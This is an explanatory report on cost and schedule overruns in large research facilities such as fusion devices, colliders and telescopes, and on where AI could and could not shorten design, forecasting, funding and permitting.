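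Contract changes, a lapse in government funding and defects delayed a project to develop electric thrusters, pushing back the start of a test in which the thrusters have to run for three and a half years. AI might help engineers find defects sooner, but it can't make the thrusters age faster. NASA now plans to shorten the test by using the thrusters on a different spacecraft that needs fewer hours from them, and officials expect this to recover some of the delay.

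GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2026), published in February, covers telescopes, research ships and upgrades to two of the LHC's detectors. All 21 projects the foundation had under way in July 2025 were within their authorised cost, but four of the seven major projects in construction had slipped by 4 to 27 months in about a year. A set of research vessels had the 27-month delay. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope, slipped by 10 months and the upgrade of the ATLAS detector by 5, while the upgrade of the CMS detector moved a month earlier. These changes are measured from the dates GAO reported in June 2024, so they leave out earlier delays.

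The foundation blamed labour shortages, underperforming contractors and uncertain budgets, among other causes. It also kept costs down by building less. In Antarctica, it will now put up one building instead of the six it had planned. An agency with a fixed budget can respond to problems by delaying a project or reducing its scope, so a project that stays within its authorised cost may still be in difficulty.

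The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, has the worst recent record. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that its major projects were a combined 30 years behind schedule in June 2025, up from 9 years in 2023, and $4.8 billion over budget, up from $2.1 billion. Two buildings at a uranium plant account for about 80 percent of the extra cost and 40 percent of the delay, but seven of the other 14 projects with baselines have also overrun their budgets by more than 20 percent or expect to do so. Officials and project documents cited poor management by the contractors that run the sites, poor work by suppliers, and higher prices for equipment and materials.

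Better software might help with coordination, which comes up in all three audits, but it would do less about a shortage of workers or a budget that Congress has not passed.

### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg thinks these explanations are incomplete. In his view, planners fail to allow for trouble that happens on almost every project, for two reasons. The first is optimism. People expect their own project to go better than similar ones did, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The second is deliberate understatement. Promoters quote a low price to win approval, knowing that governments rarely abandon a half-built project. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg argues that competition for money makes matters worse and leads to "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that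 look best on paper tend to be the ones with the most understated costs.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers in Australia, reject this account. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), they argue that "error or lie" is a false choice, since estimates can be wrong for many other reasons. They belong to a school that *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) calls "evolution theorists", who hold that costs grow mainly because a project's scope changes as people work out what they want.

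The two critics also dispute Flyvbjerg's data, as Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. They argue that his original 258 projects were not a representative sample and came from countries and decades with very different technology, laws and estimating methods. No international standard sets how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build. They also cite a study of 836 Australian transport projects, in which 66 percent finished on or under budget.

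Flyvbjerg replied that he had himself called the original sample unrepresentative in 2002, and that a later study of 2,062 projects had confirmed its results. He agrees that scope changes raise costs, but says the root cause is that planners keep underestimating them. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui answered in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods.

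Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Andalib and Mills, in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (2026), note that Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, while many of his critics would measure from the contract price, which comes later. The choice can greatly change the measured overrun. In 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, costs grew by about 350 percent on average before construction and by about 45 percent during it. One of these projects began as an upgrade to an old ski jump and ended as two new jumps and a large arena. Andalib and Mills conclude that optimism and understatement, where they occur, probably have most of their effect before construction.

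They also found that strong institutions can produce accurate estimates. Swedish infrastructure plans must pass three government approvals, each with updated costs, and the estimates at the last approval are close to the final cost. Outside reviewers check the estimates for Norwegian projects, which finish slightly under budget on average. These results suggest that overruns are not inevitable, although roads and railways are more familiar work than fusion devices.

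Neither side has much hard evidence on causes. Of the 108 papers that Andalib and Mills read closely, 61 percent relied on questionnaires or interviews that mostly asked people to rank causes by their own judgement. Causes are especially hard to separate for a first-of-a-kind machine. If engineers discover that a magnet needs a stronger support, Flyvbjerg may call it a foreseeable problem, while a critic may call it a change of scope.

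The cause of an overrun affects how AI could help. If planners are too optimistic, an impartial forecast would correct their estimates. If the scope changes because nobody has finished the design, faster design work would help. If promoters understate costs on purpose, they already know the forecast is wrong, and a better one would help only if funders insisted on seeing it.

### How much of an overrun is forecasting error

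An overrun is measured against the promised schedule, so a project can overrun because the promise was too optimistic, even when the work goes well. SpaceX builds much faster than NASA, but its schedules overran by 40 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for NASA, and the difference was not statistically significant. As Ansar and Flyvbjerg put it, SpaceX promises three years and takes four, while NASA promises about four and takes six or seven. If NASA had promised seven years each time, it would have had almost no overrun, but SpaceX would still have been nearly twice as fast.

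Reference class forecasting is the standard way to correct the promise. Flyvbjerg developed it for infrastructure from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the UK transport department was the first to adopt it. A forecaster takes three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar projects that others have already finished.
2. Work out how far each of them overran, and so how often overruns of each size occur.
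3. Place the new project in that distribution and raise its estimate to match the risk its owners will accept.

An owner who accepts an even chance of finishing late plans for the median overrun. Flyvbjerg says that clients with a single very large project more often want 80 percent certainty of finishing on time, which calls for a longer schedule.

In reactor data from Oxford Global Projects, pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, overran their schedules by 61 percent on average and by 40 percent at the median. If planners promised one in 60 months and it took 61 percent longer, it would open after about 97 months. If they had added the median overrun at the start, they would have promised it in 84 months. The reactor would open on the same day, but the recorded delay would be 13 months instead of 37. On these numbers, planners could have foreseen about two thirds of the delay.

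At Vogtle, the state's consultants foresaw a larger share of the delay, over a shorter period. In 2018 they predicted 16 of the 20 months by which Unit 3 missed its approved date, or 80 percent. That figure excludes the years the project had already lost by then.

Neither share measures how much of the delay was unavoidable. Many past projects in a reference class were badly managed, so a forecast based on their record assumes similar management in the next project, and a well-run project might finish sooner than forecast.

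Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say that adding a lump sum to an estimate because other projects overran is a gross oversimplification. Flyvbjerg accepts that the method is a simplification but says a dozen independent evaluations support its accuracy. For large research facilities, the harder problem is finding comparable past projects. Nobody has built enough colliders or fusion devices to give a reliable distribution of overruns, and a planner who uses data from tunnels, dams or nuclear plants has to guess which of them the new machine will resemble.

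Realistic dates may still save some time indirectly. A laboratory that knows when a detector will actually arrive can schedule its installation crews around it, and a government that sees realistic costs can choose a better project. However, Ansar and Flyvbjerg think Musk sets optimistic dates partly to motivate his staff and attract customers. If so, a realistic schedule might remove some of the pressure to work quickly.

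### Tests of AI schedule prediction

An AI system could in principle improve on reference class forecasting by reading a project's own drawings, orders, inspection reports and weekly schedules as well as the results of past projects. To show that the project documents help, its developers would have to show that it forecasts more accurately than reference class forecasting, which uses only the past results. In 2016 Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on real construction projects and found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

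There is much less evidence for more elaborate methods. Andalib and Mills list forecasting models among the less-studied topics in their field. Some researchers have built models from their questionnaires, but these are mostly standard regressions, and they predict cost rather than finishing dates. One group looked for early warnings of IT overruns in the language of business cases for six Dutch government projects. Six projects are too few to show how often such a method would raise false alarms or miss real overruns.

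None of these studies shows that AI can predict when a large research facility will be ready. Success figures from a company that sells such forecasts would not settle the question either, because the company can choose which projects to publish. An independent test would need many projects, forecasts that nobody could alter afterwards, and a comparison with the median overrun of similar projects. Testing on new projects would take a decade or more. Researchers could get an answer sooner from the records of finished projects, but they would have to make sure the AI's training data did not include the outcomes.

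## Designing the machine, or a smaller substitute

Unlike a better forecast, a better design can reduce the amount of work in a project by eliminating parts that are hard to make or replacing a large machine with a smaller one. AI also has some of its clearest results at the design stage, because so much of designing is done on computers.

### From requirements to frozen drawings

Designers start from requirements for what the machine has to measure and how precisely. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory in the United States, looks for ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. It has to detect changes smaller than the width of a proton in the length of a four-kilometre arm, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*.

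Physicists then simulate possible layouts and weigh the trade-offs. LIGO splits a laser beam between two arms at right angles and recombines the light, so a passing wave that stretches one arm relative to the other changes what reaches the light sensor. A stronger laser gives a steadier count of photons, but it also shakes the mirrors more. For a simple layout, the two effects together put a floor under the noise, which Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* gives as

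*S* ∝ ħ / (*m*ω²*L*²)

*S* is the noise power at angular frequency ω, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, *m* is the mass of a mirror and *L* is the length of an arm. Doubling *L* cuts *S* to a quarter but requires twice as much vacuum tube. A better arrangement of mirrors can bring the noise below the floor with the existing arms.

Engineers turn the chosen layout into detailed designs for each part, build prototypes of the riskiest ones and correct the designs. They then freeze the drawings, after which any change needs a formal review because factories and other teams are already working from them.

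Simulating, comparing options and drafting are limited by the speed of thinking. Setting the requirements is partly limited by institutions, since the scientists who will use the machine and the agencies that will pay for it have to agree on them. Building prototypes depends on when workshops and suppliers are available, and physical processes limit how fast some of the tests can run.

### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

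Until recently, computers mostly tuned the settings of detector layouts people had chosen. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) had a computer search for the layout as well. *Physical Review X* published the final version in 2025.

The three physicists estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) can form more than 100 million arrangements, each with its own settings to tune. Nobody could test them one by one, so the physicists made one template that contains a vast number of them. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter enclosed by four mirrors. Light enters the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so they can search for a layout by adjusting continuous numbers. A three-by-three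 grid has up to 187 such numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

To give the search a score to improve, the team calculated the noise at 100 frequencies across a chosen band and subtracted penalties for designs that sent too much laser power through the optics or onto the sensor. They ran the search for four targets, including supernovae and the signal from two neutron stars just after they merge. To keep the designs realistic, they took the limits on mirror quality, laser power and arm length from LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade designed by people. Finesse, an established program, simulated each candidate.

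The search program, Urania, kept a pool of thousands of designs. It ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel. Each picked a design from the pool, favouring the better ones, and adjusted the design's parameters step by step to raise the score. Other processes deleted parts that made no difference. Urania is a numerical optimiser and contains no language model or neural network. The work took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor core.

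Urania found about 50 layouts that beat Voyager, even after the team tuned Voyager's settings for the same band. A detector with half the noise can see the same event twice as far away, so the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its sensitivity. The best design for merged neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, which would mean 68.7 times as many events, according to the 2023 preprint. Caltech Experimental Gravity, the group of Rana Adhikari, one of the three physicists, now estimates that the volume is about 50 times as large. For a general-purpose detector, the group gives a gain of two to five times.

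People then needed months to work out why one of the designs was so good. The program had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before it reaches the detector. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the ring probably uses a theory for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. He thinks LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its designers had thought of it. By the cube rule, LIGO would then have covered a third to a half more volume, which is a large gain for no extra tunnel but far less than fifty-fold.

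Some of the fifty-fold gain may also be lost when the design is made buildable. The team simplified the neutron-star layout by hand, which halved its sensitivity. If that loss applied across the whole band, the gain in volume would fall by a factor of eight, to about six. The simplified designs also had far too much thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings, until the team forbade very short light paths and reran the optimisation. Some beam splitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1 percent. The calculations still omit other effects, such as noise from the system that keeps the mirrors aligned.

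Nobody has built any of the layouts. The Caltech group suggests testing the main physics of one on a small scale, in its laboratory with 40-metre arms. Software from Krenn's group had proposed a smaller experiment that used a new way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked. One laboratory can build a tabletop experiment on its own budget, whereas a new LIGO layout needs money and observing time from a whole field.

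### Faster simulation of detectors

Finesse accounted for most of the 1.5 million processor-hours, and Krenn and his colleagues suggested replacing some of its work with a neural network. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues did this in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), training a network on a million random designs to predict what Finesse would calculate. The network was fast enough to improve 200,000 designs at once. The team then checked the results with Finesse, added them to the training data and repeated the process for five rounds.

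Optimising a template with 169 settings directly with Finesse took 32 hours and 15 minutes to reach a set level of sensitivity. The network took 3 hours and 24 minutes, including the time to generate its training data, and needed 2.2 million runs of Finesse instead of 25.6 million. Within hours it also found better designs than the direct method found in five days.

The direct saving is about 29 hours of computing. LIGO's construction began in 1994 and it made its first detection in 2015, so saving 29 hours would not by itself have changed its schedule. Faster simulation helps more when it lets designers run checks they would otherwise skip. A detector has to work even though every mirror has small manufacturing errors, and finding a design that tolerates them takes thousands of slow simulations, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025). A more tolerant design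 reduces rework because fewer parts are rejected.

*ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that improves detector designs using a simulator that calculates how each setting should change. The score for each design combines quantum noise with fluctuations in the laser's power and frequency, but leaves out ground vibration and the heat of the mirrors. More capable agents would find better-scoring designs sooner, but those designs would be no closer to a working detector until someone added the missing effects to the simulator.

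### Stellarators and a conjecture from 1967

A fusion device uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, away from its walls. The field lines have to twist as they run around the ring-shaped device. A tokamak produces much of the twist by driving a strong current through the plasma, and its field is nearly the same all the way around. A stellarator gets the twist from the shape of its magnets, so it needs no strong current and avoids the sudden collapses that one can cause. But its designers have to find a complicated three-dimensional shape that holds the plasma well.

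A stellarator design program takes a trial shape for the plasma's surface, calculates the magnetic field and pressure inside it, scores the result, changes the shape and repeats. *Diffusion for Fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such search can take hours on a computing cluster. The team trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, on a database of good stellarators. Given a desired twist and ratio of ring width to tube width, the model proposed new shapes, including for values outside its training data. The company Proxima Fusion released a second open collection, with standard test problems, in *ConStellaration* (2025). These tools shorten the search for a plasma shape, but engineers still have to find coils that produce the field, leave room for shielding and can be made to a tolerance of millimetres.

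AI has also helped to settle an old question about such shapes. A plasma is in equilibrium when the magnetic force balances the pressure:

(∇ × **B**) × **B** = ∇*p*, with ∇ · **B** = 0

**B** is the magnetic field and *p* is the pressure. The equations imply that each field line stays on a surface of constant pressure. In a good device these surfaces are rings nested inside one another, with the highest pressure in the middle. In 1967 the mathematician Harold Grad conjectured that smooth solutions of this kind do not generally exist without a special symmetry. Stellarators lack the symmetries he allowed, so his conjecture cast doubt on whether an ideal one could exist even in theory.

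Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor disproved Grad's conjecture in September 2026 (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*), and a Lean version of their proof confirms the result. They planned the proof themselves in July, then used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to fill in technical details and write the Lean code. Their solutions have no magnetic field at the centre of the tube, so they don't closely resemble the inside of a fusion device.

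The same month, Landreman (2026), in *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, published solutions with a more useful twist, as explicit formulas that he had found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. One family starts from a known round solution **B**₀ in which the tension of the field lines takes a very simple form:

(**B**₀ · ∇)**B**₀ = −(*x*, *y*, 4*z*)

Landreman stretches both the ring and its field by a factor √(1 + ε) in the *x* direction and √(1 − ε) in the *y* direction. The tension is proportional to distance in each direction, so the same equation holds for the stretched field. The equation's right-hand side is the gradient of a simple function, so a pressure can still balance the field. Seen from above, the ring's centre line is still a circle, but it now rises and falls twice per circuit. The pressure surfaces around it remain perfectly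 nested.

Landreman's solutions keep one symmetry, in which half a turn about a horizontal axis leaves the shape unchanged. In October, Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, removed this symmetry in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*. They gave a small team of Gemini 4 agents Landreman's paper and its list of open questions. The agents produced promising candidates within hours, and the researchers then rederived every step. For the stretched family, the change was to add a term to the round solution before stretching it. The September counterexamples had already overturned the conjecture, and the October paper extended them. In November, *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* (2026), also produced with Gemini 4, varied how often the shape repeats around the ring.

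The results change little immediately for actual stellarators, because designers had long worked as though Grad were wrong. Their most common programs, such as VMEC and DESC, assume nested surfaces, as *MRX* (2025) explains, and Germany's Wendelstein 7-X has confined plasma in experiments since 2015. Landreman calls it reassuring to know for certain that such equilibria exist. In practice, the results are useful for checking software, because developers can now compare a program's answer with an exact one. Issan and colleagues note that the usual symmetry halves the number of unknowns a program must find, so the code for asymmetric fields needs its own tests.

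The formulas don't cover turbulence, which carries heat out of a real plasma, or the coils. Nobody knows yet whether a field can have both this kind of equilibrium and exact quasisymmetry, a hidden regularity in the field's strength that stops fast particles from drifting out.

### Where faster design stops

Krenn and his colleagues expect their method to work wherever there is an enormous number of options, a clear objective and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. A first-of-a-kind machine often lacks a reliable simulator, because it is meant to operate in conditions nobody has measured yet.

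Optimisers make this worse because they exploit any error that raises the score. When the Caltech and Max Planck team calculated noise at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies and poor in between. The team recognised the problem and added more frequencies. An error in the simulated physics would be much harder to spot without an experiment.

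Fusion has several such gaps. Since 1982 physicists have known that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power passes a threshold, but they could not reliably calculate the threshold. It took until November 2026 for a team at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, to publish a model that does so (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*). For decades it was also unclear whether alpha particles, the fast helium nuclei that fusion produces, would make turbulence worse. New simulations suggest that they help keep heat in (Camp, 2026, *The power plant players unlocking the grid*). A direct test needs a plasma that gets most of its heat from its own alpha particles, and producing one is one of the main reasons for building ITER.

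The time needed to test materials sets another limit. Fusion neutrons knock atoms in the surrounding steel out of place, and engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom. If a part has to survive 50 displacements per atom and a test source delivers ten a year, the test takes five years, no matter how quickly the part was designed. A stronger source would shorten the test, but damage that builds up much faster than in a reactor may develop differently. Spain is building a neutron source called IFMIF-DONES for such tests, so qualifying the material for one large facility depends on finishing another. AI can narrow the list of alloys worth testing. If its predictions had held up on earlier materials, they could also justify a shorter test, though a safety regulator would have to agree.

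Prototypes provide a different kind of evidence, because engineers learn most when they break one. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its spinout, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, tested a large superconducting magnet at 20 tesla, several times the field of a hospital scanner. They later deliberately cut its power at full current to see what the worst kind of failure would do. The heat melted a small part of the magnet, and the engineers used the damage to correct their models.

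AI could save more time in this cycle by removing a round of prototyping than by speeding up design. Suppose each prototype takes six months to design, twelve to make and six to test, and the part needs four rounds, for a total of 96 months. If AI cuts each design step to one month, the total falls to 76. If better simulation instead removes one round without speeding up any step, the total falls to 72. Doing both brings it to 57 months, 54 of them spent making and testing.

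### A collider with less tunnel

The largest saving would come from a machine that needs less construction. Particle colliders are long because the metal cavities that accelerate particles can add only a limited amount of energy per metre. In the International Linear Collider (ILC), a proposed machine for studying the Higgs boson, particles would gain about 30 million electronvolts per metre. Bringing its electrons and their antiparticles, positrons, to 125 billion electronvolts (GeV) each would take about eight kilometres of cavities, and the whole site would be about 20 kilometres long.

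Plasma can accelerate particles with electric fields more than a hundred times stronger than those in conventional accelerators. A dense bunch of electrons enters a plasma and drives the plasma's own electrons aside, leaving a bubble of positive charge behind it. The displaced electrons rush back and create a strong electric field at the rear of the bubble. A second bunch placed there gains energy as the first loses it. The method works much less well for positrons, because the positive charge that holds an electron bunch together pushes positrons apart.

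In 2023 Brian Foster, Richard D'Arcy and Carl Lindstrøm proposed a way around the problem, the Hybrid Asymmetric Linear Higgs Factory, or HALHF. Two beams that meet head-on provide a collision energy of

*E* = 2√(*E*₁*E*₂)

so the beams need not have equal energies. Ordinary cavities would take the positrons to only 31 GeV, and plasma would take the electrons to 500 GeV, which gives the same 250 GeV as the ILC. Their first design was about 3.3 kilometres long, and they put its cost at around $2 billion, compared with roughly $5 billion to $7 billion for the ILC.

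The collider would be about a sixth as long as the ILC, even though its plasma pushes particles more than a hundred times harder. The plasma would fill only about 80 metres, in 16 cells. Most of the rest is conventional equipment for making the driving bunches, steering the beams between cells and focusing them before they collide. Stronger plasma acceleration doesn't shorten that equipment, just as in Amdahl's law speeding up one part of a program doesn't speed up the rest.

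The estimated saving has already shrunk. A 2025 version of the design assumed weaker acceleration in the plasma and was more cautious in other ways. It would be about five kilometres long and cost nearly 4 billion Swiss francs, roughly double the first estimate. That is still well below the ILC's cost, but the increase fits the pattern in the Norwegian projects Andalib and Mills studied, where most of the cost growth came before construction.

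HALHF's proposers expect about 15 years of research before anyone could build it. Experimenters have accelerated electrons strongly in single plasma cells, but a collider must send an electron bunch through many cells in a row, each with a fresh driving bunch, without letting the electron bunch spread out. The plasma must also recover between shots and shed a great deal of heat. Physics World's *HALHF is going all in on plasma acceleration* (2026) reports an experimental milestone at CLARA, a British test facility.

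Physicists proposed accelerating particles in plasma in 1979, long before recent AI. AI could help by simulating the chain of plasma cells and tuning test accelerators, but the beam tests will still need time on the few machines that can run them.

### Smaller tokamaks

High-field magnets offer fusion a similar saving. The fusion power that a tokamak produces per cubic metre of plasma follows

*P*/*V* ∝ β²*B*⁴

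Here β is the ratio of the plasma's pressure to the magnetic pressure that holds it, and *B* is the field strength. Doubling the field at the same β gives 16 times the power from the same volume.

ITER's field is 5.3 tesla at the middle of its plasma, and the plasma ring has a radius of 6.2 metres. SPARC, a tokamak that CFS is building in Massachusetts, is designed for 12.2 tesla and a radius of 1.85 metres. The formula gives SPARC about 28 times ITER's power per cubic metre at equal β. SPARC's designers chose a lower β to keep the plasma further from instability, so they expect about 12 times ITER's power per cubic metre. That is 140 megawatts from about 20 cubic metres, while ITER aims for 500 megawatts from more than 800. A smaller ring also needs less steel to weld and a smaller building around it.

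The gain comes from a superconducting tape that still carries a large current in a very strong magnetic field, though supplies of it are limited. *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026), CFS's own account, traces the approach to an MIT tokamak that set a record for plasma pressure in 2016. AI played no part in choosing this approach. Google DeepMind now works with CFS on simulating SPARC's plasma and controlling it during operation.

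Small size creates problems of its own. The magnets have to withstand forces that grow with the square of the field, and at 20 tesla the field presses on them with about 1,600 times the pressure of the atmosphere. Heat leaving the plasma lands on a smaller area of wall. A small power plant would also have less room for the shielding that protects the magnets from neutrons, and the magnets' useful life would depend on how much radiation the tape can withstand.

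CFS is already designing that plant, called ARC, and published five peer-reviewed papers on its physics in June 2026 (Proctor 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). SPARC, the smaller machine, is meant to test much of that physics, so its results could still change ARC's design.

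## Money, sites, permits and licences

Building from a finished design requires money, land and legal permission. AI can help prepare the documents for all three, but a parliament, a landowner or a regulator still has to agree.

### Yearly budgets and shared costs

Large research facilities take years to build, but the US Congress funds science agencies one year at a time. An agency can plan ten years of construction but cannot commit a future Congress to paying for it. The amount Congress provides can also differ widely from what the White House requests. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan.

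A low yearly limit makes a project slower and also more expensive, because the project has to keep its core staff and offices for longer. If *W* is the cost of the work itself, *B* the yearly budget and *F* the yearly cost of keeping the team together, construction takes

*T* = *W* / (*B* − *F*)

A project with $2 billion of work and a budget of $400 million a year, of which $60 million pays for the team, takes 5.9 years. If the legislature allows only $250 million a year, the project takes 10.5 years, and its total cost rises from about $2.35 billion to $2.63 billion. AI that halved the cost of the team would shorten the slower project to 9.1 years, but raising the budget back to $400 million would save more than three times as much time.

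Sharing the cost among countries reduces the burden on each but requires more governments to agree. CERN handles this through a treaty. Each of its 25 member states has one vote on the CERN Council and pays a share of the yearly budget based on its national income. A member can't easily cut its payment over one project it dislikes, so CERN can plan further ahead than an agency that depends on a yearly funding vote.

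### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, a planned ring 87 kilometres around in Texas, would have collided protons at about three times the energy of the LHC. President Reagan approved it in 1987, when the estimated cost was $4.4 billion. Simulations later suggested that too much of the beam would be lost in the magnets, so the designers widened the magnets' opening from four centimetres to five and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the main ring. These changes helped push the official estimate to $8.25 billion in 1991, and by 1993 it was about $11 billion. The Department of Energy had counted on roughly $1.7 billion from other countries, but Japan, the most likely large donor, never committed.

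In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted by a margin of one to keep the planned space station, and the next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. The Senate tried to save the collider, but Congress cancelled it in October. By then the government had spent about $2 billion, and crews had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. CERN's Council approved the LHC 14 months later.

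Today's simulations would probably have revealed the magnet problem before Congress saw the first cost estimate. A more accurate estimate might have led to a steadier project, or to Congress rejecting it in 1987. No analysis could have secured Japan's money or persuaded members who had come to Washington to cut the deficit.

### The Thirty Meter Telescope

The Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) would have a mirror 30 metres across, with about nine times the area of the largest in use today. Its partners include Californian universities and institutes in Japan, India and Canada. Astronomers spent about five years measuring the air above several mountains before the partners chose Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2009. Many Native Hawaiians regard its summit as sacred.

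Hawaii granted a building permit for the Thirty Meter Telescope in 2011. Protesters blocked the road to the site in 2015, and that December the state's supreme court cancelled the permit because the land board had approved it before hearing the objectors' case. The board issued a new permit in 2017. In July 2019 protesters blocked the road again, and construction has not resumed. Meanwhile, the estimated cost rose from about $1.4 billion to at least $2.4 billion.

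Decisions by several bodies in 2026 did not settle whether the Thirty Meter Telescope will be built. In June, opponents served the project with a notice to stop pursuing construction on Mauna Kea (Maui Now, 2026, *Notice to Cease and Desist pursuit of TMT construction on Maunakea*). Spain offered up to €1 billion to move the project to La Palma in the Canary Islands, with €400 million for construction and the rest in loans. The partners declined in September because they could not agree on how to structure the financing (Dayton, 2026, *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal*).

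According to University of Hawaiʻi News' *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites* (2026), the University of Hawaii, which manages the land, changed its plan for the summit in November to favour reusing old observatory sites over building on undisturbed ground. The article also reports that the university has agreed to reduce or waive the project's rent, since the telescope lacks sustained access to its site, and that a new state authority will take over the land by December 2029. The telescope could not be finished before then. Dayton (2026), in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents’ Vote*, sees a new path for the project, but also a risk of more protests.

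On 2 December NSF moved the Thirty-Meter Telescope into its final design phase, which a project must complete before NSF will consider paying to build it. According to the *NSF statement on advancing the Thirty-Meter Telescope to the Final Design Phase*, finishing this phase does not guarantee construction, and the project isn't asking for federal money at present. In its May 2025 budget request, NSF had chosen a rival, the Giant Magellan Telescope (2025), for the same phase. Congress then directed NSF to advance both, "at no cost to the Federal Government".

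AI could help engineers adapt the telescope's design to a reused site, or help the partners compare ways to finance the telescope. It might have warned the partners in 2009 that opposition would be strong, but people in Hawaii could also have told them this. Many opponents object to having the telescope on the mountain at all, and better calculations would not resolve that objection.

### The Future Circular Collider

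CERN's proposed successor to the LHC would sit in a tunnel 90.7 kilometres long, about 200 metres underground on average. It would start as an electron-positron collider costing about 15.3 billion Swiss francs, and a proton collider could replace it in the same tunnel around the 2070s. For the 2025 feasibility study, planners compared about 100 layouts to find one that suited the rock, the roads and the available surface land. AI could extend this search to many more layouts and update each one's cost estimate as survey crews drill.

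In December 2025 the European Strategy Group, which advises the CERN Council on priorities, recommended the electron–positron collider as CERN's next flagship, with a cheaper version as the fallback. The Council scheduled its decision on the strategy for May 2026. The strategy ranks options but does not release construction money, and the Council planned a vote around 2028 on whether to build the collider. Digging could then begin in the early 2030s, with first collisions in the mid to late 2040s.

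Money is the main obstacle to CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider. Germany, which pays about a fifth of CERN's budget, said in 2024 that it could not afford the plan as it stood. Private donors pledged about $1 billion in December 2025, roughly 5 percent of the cost. CERN would pay a large share from its regular budget, which also has to fund the LHC until about 2041. Even if AI finished every remaining study tomorrow, the Council could bring its vote forward by perhaps two years, and member states would still have to find the money. AI may help most by making tunnelling or magnets cheaper, which would make their decision easier.

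### The steps of a US environmental review

Once a project has backers, it usually needs formal reviews. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as funding a telescope or licensing a reactor, before they go ahead. The Act obliges the agency to examine the harm and publish its findings, but not to choose the least harmful option. A full review has six steps:

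1. The agency decides how much study the project needs. Routine actions fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need very little. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a shorter environmental assessment. If it expects significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement.
2. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public what it should study.
3. Staff and contractors survey the site, compare alternatives, including not building at all, and write a draft.
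4. The public and other agencies comment on the draft.
5. The agency answers the comments and publishes a final statement.
6. The agency publishes its decision and the reasons for it.

Opponents can then sue. Other laws add parallel steps. The National Historic Preservation Act, for example, requires consultation on historic and sacred places.

About 99 percent of reviews are of the two shorter kinds, and a large research facility can qualify for one. The Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment will send a beam of neutrinos, particles that barely interact with matter, from Illinois to detectors in a former gold mine in South Dakota. Its *Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE), Far Detector Technical Design Report, Volume III* (2020) records that an environmental assessment, one of the shorter reviews, ended in September 2015 with a finding of no significant impact. Construction was still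 under way a decade later.

### How long the reviews take

The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the Act, publishes figures for environmental impact statements, the longest kind of review. From 2010 to 2018, these reviews took an average of 4.5 years from the notice of intent to the decision, with a median of 3.5 years. The council's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) divides the average as follows.

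| Period | Average time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to draft | 2 years 8 months | 58% |
| Draft to final statement | 1 year 5 months | 32% |
| Final statement to decision | 5 months | 9% |

NSF completed only three statements in those years, and they took 3.6 years on average. The Department of Energy's 16 took a median of 2.7 years, but a few very slow reviews pulled the average up to 4.2.

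The median time from notice of intent to final environmental impact statement fell from 43 months for statements finished in 2019 to 26 months for those finished in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

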